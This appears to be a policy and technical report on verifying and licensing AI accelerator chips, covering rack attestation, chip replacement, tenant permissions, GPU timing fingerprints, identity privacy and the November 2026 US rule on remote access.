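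With Vera Rubin, NVIDIA extends its protection from single devices to the rack. The hardware encrypts traffic between accelerators, between accelerators and processors, and to other devices. Customers can verify the processors, accelerators, network cards and software.

However, 72 genuine signatures don't prove that 72 chips are in the same rack. An operator could move one chip to another building and relay its challenges there, or let a different genuine chip answer in its place. In a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, listed protection against relay and substitution among the industry's open problems.

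As a possible remedy, neighbouring chips could time signals to each other over the cables inside the rack. A signal crosses two metres of copper and returns in about 20 nanoseconds, whereas a relay to a building a kilometre away adds 10,000 nanoseconds. Because distances inside a rack are so short, even a small detour would stand out, unlike in a location check over the internet.

### Intel's servers with several processors

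Intel has for years sold processors that can share one identity, though only a few at a time. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create secure enclaves, areas of memory that even the operating system can't read. On a single-processor machine, an enclave's keys come from a secret in that processor's fuses. On a server with two processors, the operating system may move a program from one to the other. If each processor used its own secret, the enclave's keys would change with the move and it couldn't read its own stored data. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains how the server gets one shared identity while each processor's permanent key stays on its chip.

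When someone starts a newly assembled server, the following happens:

1. The processors set up secure connections with each other and generate random keys for the server as a whole, called platform keys.
2. Each processor encrypts a copy of the platform keys with its own permanent key, and the server stores the copies in flash memory. If one processor fails, the others can still read theirs.
3. The processors produce a manifest, a list of themselves that each one signs. It includes the platform keys, encrypted so that only the registration service can read them.
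4. The registration service, which Intel runs, checks that every processor is genuine, compatible with the others and not revoked. It can then certify the key that vouches for the server's attestations.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the same registration step for TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

The consequences of a later change depend on its type, according to Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components*:

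| Change | What the server has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Someone removes a processor | Nothing |
| Someone puts the same processors in different sockets | Nothing |
| Intel releases a security update for the processors' built-in code | The server makes an extra platform key and registers it, generally no more than twice a year |
| Someone adds or replaces a processor | The registration service approves the new processor, and the server restarts |
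| The owner resets SGX | The server makes new platform keys and registers from the beginning |

When a technician replaces a processor, the start-up firmware detects that the new one has no valid copy of the platform keys. The firmware turns SGX off and writes a request, which software on the server sends to the registration service. The service looks up the new processor and checks that it fits the existing server. If the processor passes, the service returns a membership certificate with the processor's public key. The server then restarts, and the existing processors check the certificate and a signature from the new processor before they share the platform keys. Enclaves work again only after the keys are shared.

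The signature matters because the certificate request is unsigned. Anyone who controls the server could request a certificate for a processor elsewhere, but that processor would have to sign before receiving any keys.

An owner can avoid the approval step by resetting SGX, but enclaves then lose access to data they encrypted under the old platform keys. Sites without internet access can carry a manifest out and register it later, but after a replacement, SGX will not start until the service responds. Intel warns that the procedure may not suit such sites.

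Intel's scheme prevents an unknown processor from joining and reading secrets, which is the right priority for protecting data. But someone can remove a processor without the scheme reporting it, and an export regulator cares most about chips that leave. A rack identity based on the same scheme would stay valid with only 71 of its 72 chips, so an auditor would also have to count them.

The shared keys are another problem. Intel's registration service receives a secret from which it can derive the server's signing keys, so Johnson and colleagues allow each server only one registration service at a time. Rival countries would probably prefer a signed list of public keys, since each could check it without learning any secrets.

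### What a permission should cover

A permission could name a chip, a rack, a whole cluster or a site. The table shows how 461 replacements a year would affect each kind of permission in the invented fleet, assuming every chip the permission covers stops for an hour while the issuer signs a new permission.

| Permission covers | New permissions a year | Chips that stop each time | Chip-hours lost a year | What happens to a chip that someone takes away |
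|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 461 | 1 | 461 | It runs until its own permission ends |
| One rack | 461, or 3.6 per rack | 72 | 33,000 | It can't run without the rest of its rack |
| The whole cluster | 461 | 9,216 | 4.2 million | It can't run without the rest of the cluster |
| A site | None, if any chip there counts | None | None | It fails the next location check, if it is far enough away |

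Under a cluster-wide permission, the operator would lose 5% of the fleet's capacity, as much as losing every chip that failed for an entire year. A site permission loses no capacity when parts change, but a location check identifies only a region, so the operator could add unapproved chips unless the permission also set a maximum number.

With a rack permission, a chip has to confirm that enough of its listed neighbours are present before it runs. If the rule required 68 of the rack's 72 chips, the rack could keep running with one tray missing. A thief couldn't use a chip stolen on its own, but moving a healthy chip to another rack would mean changing both racks' lists.

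It is probably best to give each chip its own permission and keep a separate list for each rack that controls only the fast links. If the operator replaces a chip and forgets to update the list, the new chip can't work with its neighbours, but the neighbours keep running. A chip's permission also stays valid when the chip moves to another rack at the same site.

### Limits on how many chips can work together

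Some proposals would restrict the size of a cluster, so that anyone could use a small group of chips but a very large training run would need approval. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap in addition to the fixed set. Each chip would check the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and would refuse connections above the cap. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, could change the cap.

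A chip or switch can detect what it is directly connected to, but not how large the whole cluster is. Suppose each chip may exchange data with only two others. All 9,216 chips in the hypothetical fleet could still form a ring, in which each chip adds its results to those from one neighbour and passes the total to the next. The fleet could then train one model without any chip exceeding its limit. To limit the cluster as a whole, the chips need a trustworthy list of every chip in it.

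O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the traffic that leaves a chip and giving the keys only to approved members. In 2025 they noted that the H100 had circuits to encrypt its connection to the server, but that the fast links between chips would probably need their own. Vera Rubin does encrypt those links, so much of the hardware now exists. But NVIDIA built this encryption to keep customers' data private. To enforce a limit, someone other than the operator would have to control who gets the keys.

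Such a limit would also be easier to break than a licence on every chip. An attacker could connect two supposedly separate groups by compromising only a few chips. The groups could then train one model together by working on different data and periodically exchanging averaged updates. Developers are getting better at training over slow connections, which would weaken any limit that relies on keeping groups apart.

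Chips in a fixed set also break. At the assumed 5% a year, a rack that could never accept a replacement would lose about 16 of its 72 accelerators in five years. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open research question. One possible answer, based on Intel's membership certificates, is for existing members to admit a new chip once an outside service has approved it. But someone who stole that service's key could admit any number of chips, so members should also admit a new chip only if an old one is removed from the list.

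### Ordinary maintenance that looks suspicious

NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin racks to keep running during repairs. Technicians can pull out a compute tray while the others continue, and a partly filled rack still works. If a switch tray goes offline, the rack sends traffic through the remaining ones, and operators can update the switches' software without stopping work. A system that required the same parts, links and firmware every day would raise false alarms over these changes.

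Rerouted traffic is the easiest case because the group's members stay the same. The verifier should check which devices are in the group and ignore the routes between them. If the links are encrypted, a device outside the group can't read the traffic on any route. During a software update, the verifier should accept both the old and new software fingerprints for a few days.

Spare accelerators need more care because they belong to no rack and usually have no power. At the assumed failure rate, the invented fleet needs 38 spares for a month's supply. The operator could register them as spares with no permission to run, and plug them in for a check every few months. A repaired chip may return to a different rack. If the old rack's list still included it, the same identity would appear in two places, as it would if someone had copied its key.

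Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to raise few false alarms and to allow regular maintenance or tolerate the failure of some hardware. These goals can conflict with security, because a rule that tolerates a missing tray applies no matter why the tray is missing.

### Replacing a chip step by step

Suppose chip 0417 in the invented fleet starts to produce errors. The operator could replace it as follows:

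1. **Quarantine.** The operator moves work off the tray and reports the fault before anyone removes it. If chip 0417 can still sign, it answers one last challenge, which proves that it was there that day. The replacement has no access to the fast links yet.
2. **Attest.** Once the technician has installed the replacement, the verifier challenges every part of the tray, since someone could have exchanged more than one. The new chip has to pass the usual identity and location checks, and must not be on another rack's list.
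3. **Amend the list.** The issuer signs a new version that removes chip 0417 and adds its replacement. The rack also changes the keys for its encrypted links, so that the old chip can't rejoin.
4. **Reissue.** The issuer signs a permission for the new chip and stops renewing the old one. If it did this before the list was amended, both chips could be running at once.
5. **Return the faulty part.** The operator sends chip 0417 to the maker, which confirms that it has arrived and tries to read its identity. If the maker hasn't received the chip within, say, 30 days, the registry lists it as missing.

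Without the last step, claiming that a chip broke becomes the easiest way to hide that someone sold it. Operators may be tempted to skip this step because the rack is already working again. If the maker repairs chip 0417, it keeps its identity and returns as a spare, with no permission until it joins another rack.

### How long a grace period should last

Replacement parts arrive late and technicians have other work, so a rack needs to be able to run for a while with a chip missing. If the rack list controls the fast links, the rack could keep them on for a grace period of *g* days after a chip stops responding. If nobody has replaced or accounted for the chip by then, the links would shut down and the rack's large jobs would stop.

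Suppose replacement times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one day, so most are quick and a few take much longer. A fraction e^(−*g*) of replacements are still unfinished after *g* days, and those take one more day on average. Each overdue replacement idles the 68 accelerators in the other trays.

| Grace period | Racks stopped a year | Chip-hours lost a year | Ordinary faults in the fleet during one grace period |
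|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 752,000 | None |
| 1 day | 170 | 277,000 | 1.3 |
| 3 days | 23 | 37,000 | 3.8 |
| 7 days | Fewer than 1 | 700 | 8.8 |
| 30 days | None | None | 38 |

The last column shows how many stolen chips an operator could pass off as faults. Four missing chips would stand out in a single day, but not in a month with 38 real failures. A thief also has the whole grace period to move a chip before anyone asks about it. Three days seems reasonable here, because a longer period saves little computing time and makes theft much easier to hide.

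A grace period for each rack isn't safe by itself. If every rack may run with one tray missing, the operator could remove one tray from each of the 128 racks and keep 512 chips elsewhere for three days. The issuer should therefore also limit the number of missing trays across the fleet. On the same assumptions, the operator has 1.3 trays out for repair on average, and more than six out for only about three hours a year. A limit of six trays would reduce the possible loss from 512 chips to 24. A coolant leak could still damage ten trays at once, so the operator needs a way to call in an inspector after an unusual accident and keep the other racks running.

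The grace period should apply only to missing chips, not new ones, since a rack can wait for a replacement to pass its checks. The issuer should also add up each chip's absences over the year. Otherwise the operator could return each tray just before its three days ran out, send out another, and always have two dozen chips working elsewhere.

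## Applying permissions to chips shared by many tenants

A chip can stay in one rack, under one owner, and still have a new user every hour. Suppose a university uses chip 0417 in the invented fleet in the morning, a bank uses it in the afternoon, and a company that US rules would bar from buying it uses it in the evening. The chip's key and location are the same all day, so an inventory audit finds nothing wrong. Petrie's licences specify a chip but not a tenant, so an issuer that objects to the evening customer can only stop the chip for everyone.

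### What a chip can detect about its user

Operators share accelerators in four main ways:

| Form of sharing | What the tenant gets | What the chip can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server | Every chip in the machine, and usually the choice of operating system | Which firmware and settings it is running, but not that a new tenant has arrived |
| Virtual machine | One or more whole chips, attached to a rented virtual computer | That a driver has started it, and in confidential-computing mode, that commands still come from the same virtual machine |
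| Time slices | A turn on the chip, often for only milliseconds | That several programs are taking turns, under labels that the server's software assigns |
| Hardware partitions | A fixed share of the chip's circuits and memory | Which partition each command belongs to |

In all of these cases, the customer's name is stored in the operator's account system, not on the chip. That system also records which virtual machine or partition the customer is renting. Many people use chips without renting them, by sending questions to an AI model that another company runs. The chip then runs one program for thousands of users and can't distinguish between them.

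NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can have up to seven partitions, so withdrawing one chip's permission can stop seven tenants. If a suspect rents one partition on each of 100 chips, stopping those chips could also shut down 600 partitions rented by other people. Billing tenants for their own use would also require a separate meter for each partition, because a meter that counts a chip's clock cycles runs down at the same rate for one tenant as for seven.

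### Three ways to assign the permission

Suppose a software company rents two racks of the invented fleet, 144 chips, for 48 hours, or 6,912 chip-hours. It rents 72 more chips from a second provider for the same job, and lets a partner firm use 36 of the Malaysian chips for the last six hours. Ten hours into the job, the issuer learns that the company is a front for a buyer who isn't allowed to have these chips.

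In the simplest design, the operator holds the permission and is responsible for its tenants. Each chip has an ordinary 7-day licence, and the operator checks the company's documents before opening an account. The job uses 29% of each chip's weekly allowance. The operator includes this usage in its price and bills the company from its own records, which the company can't check. Nobody adds the 72 chips at the second provider to the 144 in Malaysia, and the partner is named only in its contract with the company.

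When the issuer discovers the front, it can tell the operator to close the account, which an honest operator can do in minutes. If the operator refuses, the issuer can only stop renewing the chips' licences. If renewals are spread evenly over the week, just 23% of the licences expire in the remaining 38 hours. Stopping those chips might interrupt the job, but it would also deny them to the next tenants, who have done nothing wrong.

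In a second design, each tenant holds a shorter permission that the operator has delegated to it:

1. The issuer signs a permission for the operator, which contains the operator's public key and an allowance for each chip.
2. The operator signs a six-hour permission for one chip, which contains the tenant's public key and part of that chip's allowance.
3. The chip sends the tenant's software a nonce, and the software signs it with the tenant's private key.
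4. The chip checks all the signatures and confirms that the tenant's allowance fits within the operator's. It then starts a separate meter for this tenant.

The two-rack job needs 1,152 of these short permissions. The operator signs them, which adds no work for the issuer and lets tenants keep running if the issuer fails briefly. Even if every chip in the fleet had seven partitions and each needed a new permission every hour, the operator would sign only about 18 a second. When the front is exposed, the operator stops signing, and the job ends within six hours without affecting anyone else.

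Billing also improves, because the chip can sign the final reading on the tenant's meter. If the company finishes six hours early, it never requests the last 144 permissions and pays for 864 fewer chip-hours. The company can sign an even shorter permission for the partner, which requires the chip to check one more signature. But the company could also run the partner's program under its own key without the chip detecting it, so delegation records a subtenant only if the tenant wants it recorded.

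The second provider issues its own permissions. If both providers use the same public key for the company and report their totals, the issuer can see that one customer has 216 chips. But the operators decide which name goes with which key, so an operator that wants to keep a forbidden customer can register it under a false name.

The third design takes that decision away from the operator. The chip checks its own licence and a tenant permission issued by an independent body, such as a regulator, and runs only while both are valid. That body can then stop the front company at both providers without stopping any other tenant.

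But a permission that works at any provider can be used twice. With an allowance of 10,000 chip-hours, the company could present the same file to both providers and use 20,000, because chips in one building can't read the meters in another. The issuer has to divide the allowance between providers in advance or keep a central count, which works only if both providers are online. Two services can also fail. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and the failures are independent, at least one is down about 2% of the time. The independent body could also shut a company out of rented computing everywhere, a much greater power than switching off a few racks.

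The second design seems the best compromise for ordinary rentals, while the third may be worth the trouble for customers who want thousands of chips. Both would need chips with a meter for each tenant and a way to check tenants' keys, so neither could start soon. All three designs require someone to find out who is behind each tenant's key, and a front company with convincing documents would still get a valid permission.

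### What a tenant can verify

A tenant that wants to hide a valuable model from the operator has to check the virtual machine and the GPU together, because a sound virtual machine could be sending data to a fake GPU, and a genuine GPU could be taking commands from a machine that the operator can read. The two checks fit together as follows:

1. The tenant's own server, which holds the key to the encrypted model, sends a nonce to the rented virtual machine.
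2. The server's processor signs a report that contains the nonce, a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software, and a public key that the virtual machine has just created.
3. The virtual machine's driver sets up an encrypted connection with the GPU, and the GPU signs its own report.
4. The tenant's server checks both reports and then sends the model's key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.

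The software fingerprint links the two reports. If it matches a version the tenant has approved, the tenant knows the virtual machine will refuse to work with a GPU that fails its check.

A tenant on a licensed chip would also want to know that the licence won't run out before the job finishes. The operator could show the licence file, and the tenant could check the issuer's signature. But the file gives only the original allowance, so the chip would have to sign a current meter reading as well.

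A tenant on a longer lease can certify the device itself. In an example from the Open Compute Project, the tenant issues a certificate for a key that depends on the device's first firmware and its owner's configuration, so a change to either deactivates the certificate. The tenant then knows that something has changed, though it may only be a routine update. A tenant that ends its lease should revoke the certificate, because the operator could reactivate it by restoring the old settings.

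Having tenants certify the devices they use suits a company that leases whole machines for months. It would be impractical for hourly rentals, and a tenant with one-seventh of a GPU would be certifying a device that six other tenants also use.

### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Some rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, don't offer tenants attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, from June 2026, describes a test that a tenant can run as an ordinary program. A GPU contains many processing units, and each one is nearer to some parts of the memory than to others. The program has one unit at a time read from a series of memory locations and times each read. The reads bypass the unit's private cache, which would hide the differences. The result is a table of the delays between each unit and each memory region.

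The program reduces the table to a short summary. The certificate contains fingerprints of the summary, the program, its settings and the raw data. Anyone can check the certificate later without a GPU. Using five rented GPUs, the paper tests whether the certificate can identify a particular GPU, its type and its approximate location.

To test identity, the program measured an RTX 5090 at full load 358 times in six hours. The typical variation for one unit was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, so the pattern is very stable. A classifier then distinguished this GPU's timing profiles from those of an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but counting the units would have done the same, because the two GPUs are different products with 170 and 188 units. The paper relies on earlier research for evidence that two GPUs of the same model also differ. The experiment therefore gives a tenant little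 evidence that the method would detect a swap between two chips of the same model.

The evidence on GPU type is stronger:

| GPU | Pattern in the delays | Extra delay between the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | No division | None |
| H200 | Two groups of 66 units | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Two groups of 74 units | 30 cycles |

The B200 has two pieces of silicon in one package, and the test detects the crossing between them. A provider that charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have to fake this pattern as well as the model name.

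The location test uses the same distance limit as an inventory audit, with public measuring stations as the servers. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, the program timed signals from the machine to 30 stations. The tightest limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of the 11 false locations tested, according to the paper's text. (Its table lists only nine rejected locations and Reykjavik, which was not ruled out.) Timing signals from many stations to the machine worked better. For the B200, 169 stations replied, but one distant station reported an impossibly short delay. The other 168 put the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest station's delay of 0.79 ms gives a strict limit of 79 km. The same method placed the V100 within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest reliable station was further away.

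The paper argues that a provider can't get around the location test by relaying messages, because another GPU would have a different timing pattern. This looks too optimistic if the provider is dishonest. The stations time a reply from the server's network port, while a full set of GPU measurements takes about 2.5 seconds on a B200. A provider could leave a cheap server in Sofia to answer the stations and forward the tenant's program to a GPU in another country. The provider also controls the server that returns the results, so it could send back a saved copy of the right pattern, which isn't secret.

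The paper acknowledges that its method isn't tamper-proof and that attestation with the maker's keys is stronger where it exists. It also doesn't study how other tenants' work affects the timing, which would matter on a partitioned GPU. The test still looks useful as a low-effort way to detect that a provider has supplied the wrong product.

### Keeping identities private

A chip's permanent identity is useful to auditors, but also to anyone else who can see it. Suppose the software company gives two customers attestations to show that it processed their data securely. If both attestations contain chip 0417's certificate, the customers can work out that they share a supplier, and perhaps when each job ran.

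A competitor could also use the certificates to estimate the size of the operator's fleet. It could rent 300 chips on Monday and 300 on Friday, and record their identities each time. If the operator assigns chips at random and ten appear on both days, the fleet has about 300 × 300 / 10 = 9,000 chips. This estimate is within 3% of the example fleet's actual size and takes as little as 600 chip-hours of rental. By renting repeatedly, the competitor could learn when the operator adds chips or moves them to another site.

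AMD's server processors sign reports for confidential virtual machines, and cloud providers can choose between two kinds of signing key. The first is unique to each processor, so anyone can recognise that processor again. The second is a key that AMD creates for one cloud provider, which loads it into all its processors. An outsider then learns that the processor is genuine and which provider uses it, but not which processor it is. The provider also has to remove the processor's identification number from the report, because that number would still identify the processor.

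Sharing a key prevents an outside auditor from counting processors, because one processor could produce the responses expected from thousands. If a thief extracts the key, AMD also has to revoke it for every processor that uses it. A shared key may also provide incomplete privacy. In a joint attestation, an NVIDIA GPU sends a certificate for its own device identity, which makes the machine recognisable even if the processor beside it is anonymous. A verifier that both sides trust could avoid this by checking the GPU's certificate and passing on only the result.

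With anonymous group signatures, each chip has its own private key, but anyone can check signatures from every chip in the group with a single public key. A valid signature shows that some chip in the group signed, but not which one. Intel used one such scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, for its secure enclaves before moving to other methods. If someone publishes a stolen private key, verifiers can recognise and reject signatures made with it without affecting the rest of the group.

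Plain group signatures are just as bad for counting chips, but adding a tag for each audit helps. The chip computes the tag as *t* = *f*(*k*, *e*), where *k* is its private key, *e* is a label for that audit and *f* is a one-way function. It proves that it computed the tag correctly without revealing *k*. Its tag stays the same throughout an audit, so it can't be counted twice, but changes in the next audit, and nobody can connect the two tags.

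| Signing key | What outsiders can link | Can an auditor count the chips? | Can an auditor tell which chips are missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to each chip | Every answer from the same chip | Yes | Yes |
| Shared across a provider | Answers from the same provider | No | No |
| Anonymous group signature | Answers from the same group | No | No |
| Group signature with an audit tag | Answers from one chip during one audit | Yes | No |

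An auditor using tags would learn that 9,150 of the 9,216 chips had answered, but could not give investigators the serial numbers of four missing chips or notice that the same four were missing every month. Export control therefore needs the unique key. Tenants and their customers usually need to know only that a chip is genuine. It would make sense for chips to support both methods and reveal their permanent identity only to verifiers that the operator or the law has approved.

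If timing patterns do distinguish GPUs of the same model, a tenant could recognise a chip it had rented before, even if the chip's key and certificate were hidden.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, the US government treated renting out a chip differently from shipping one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) introduced one exception, making customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip exports to China.

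BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes much further. It requires an export licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS announced it on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its writing.

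The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a chip like the H100, BIS multiplies the peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is therefore about 758 such chips, which agrees with the figure of roughly 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the invented fleet's chips had the same performance, ten and a half of its 128 racks would reach the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold low and notes that the rule it replaces would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

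It isn't clear how this number applies to shared chips. The measure depends on speed, not hours of use, so a tenant with 800 chips for an afternoon seems to exceed it, while one with 700 chips all year doesn't. If seven tenants take turns on 800 chips, each has access to all 800 for a seventh of the time. Law firms also describe the total in different ways. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the computing power supplied to a single restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to the computing power that restricted companies together receive at a data centre. An operator with ten Chinese customers using 100 chips each would be under the threshold on the first reading and over it on the second.

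Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily stop them from being counted together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts data centres as one system if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data.

A new customer can also trigger a licence requirement for chips that never move. If a data centre later starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and whoever has the chips needs a licence. Data centres that already supplied such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Systems used only to recommend products or content to customers are exempt, but the exporter must report that use to BIS.

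The duty to check customers extends along the supply chain. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know about their customers' customers. In the earlier example, that would include the partner firm, which never dealt with the operator.

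Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to or within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions each month. If the hypothetical operator has no American parent, it may need a licence even for replacement chips. The exemption doesn't cover the worldwide rule on remote access, which also applies to data centres that American companies run.

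### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may lack the authority for parts of its rule. WilmerHale points out that the agency had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought the law had to change. A foreign operator that challenged the rule could ask why BIS no longer needed the bill.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would add remote access to the main export control law alongside exports and transfers. Its definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access. BIS could require licences and impose penalties, but only after a finding that use of the item could seriously threaten US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

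The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, and it isn't among the three chip bills that Eastland listed in December as cleared for the annual defence package. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time a new Congress starts on 3 January 2027. One of those three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, may serve part of the same purpose. The Korea Times reported that the White House had added provisions to it on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres.

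### What identity checks can contribute

Chip identities help with only some of the duties in the November rule:

| What an operator or exporter has to establish | What chip identities can show | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The chips went to the declared data centre | Which chips respond, and roughly where they are | Site visits, and records of chips in storage |
| The total computing power at linked sites | The number and model of the chips | Records of how the sites share work |
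| How much one customer uses | Nothing today, but meters for each tenant could show it | Proof of who holds the tenant's key |
| Who owns the customer | Nothing | Company registers and ownership documents |
| Whether the customer supplies someone else | Only subtenants that the customer declares | Contracts, questions and audits |
| Whether the work qualifies as a recommender system | Nothing | Evidence about the software and its output |

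Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA is making a requirement for some overseas cloud providers, can help with the first two rows but not with the others.

The monthly reports for American-owned recipients include the parties, the product, its performance and the quantity, but not serial numbers, according to the National Law Review. BIS could learn from a report that a supplier had sent 72 chips to Malaysia, but it couldn't check from the report alone whether the 72 chips responding there were the same ones. Adding serial numbers would improve the reports with little extra work, because the maker already has them. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could reveal chips that never arrived or are sitting idle, but officials would still have to ask the operator for its customer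 list.
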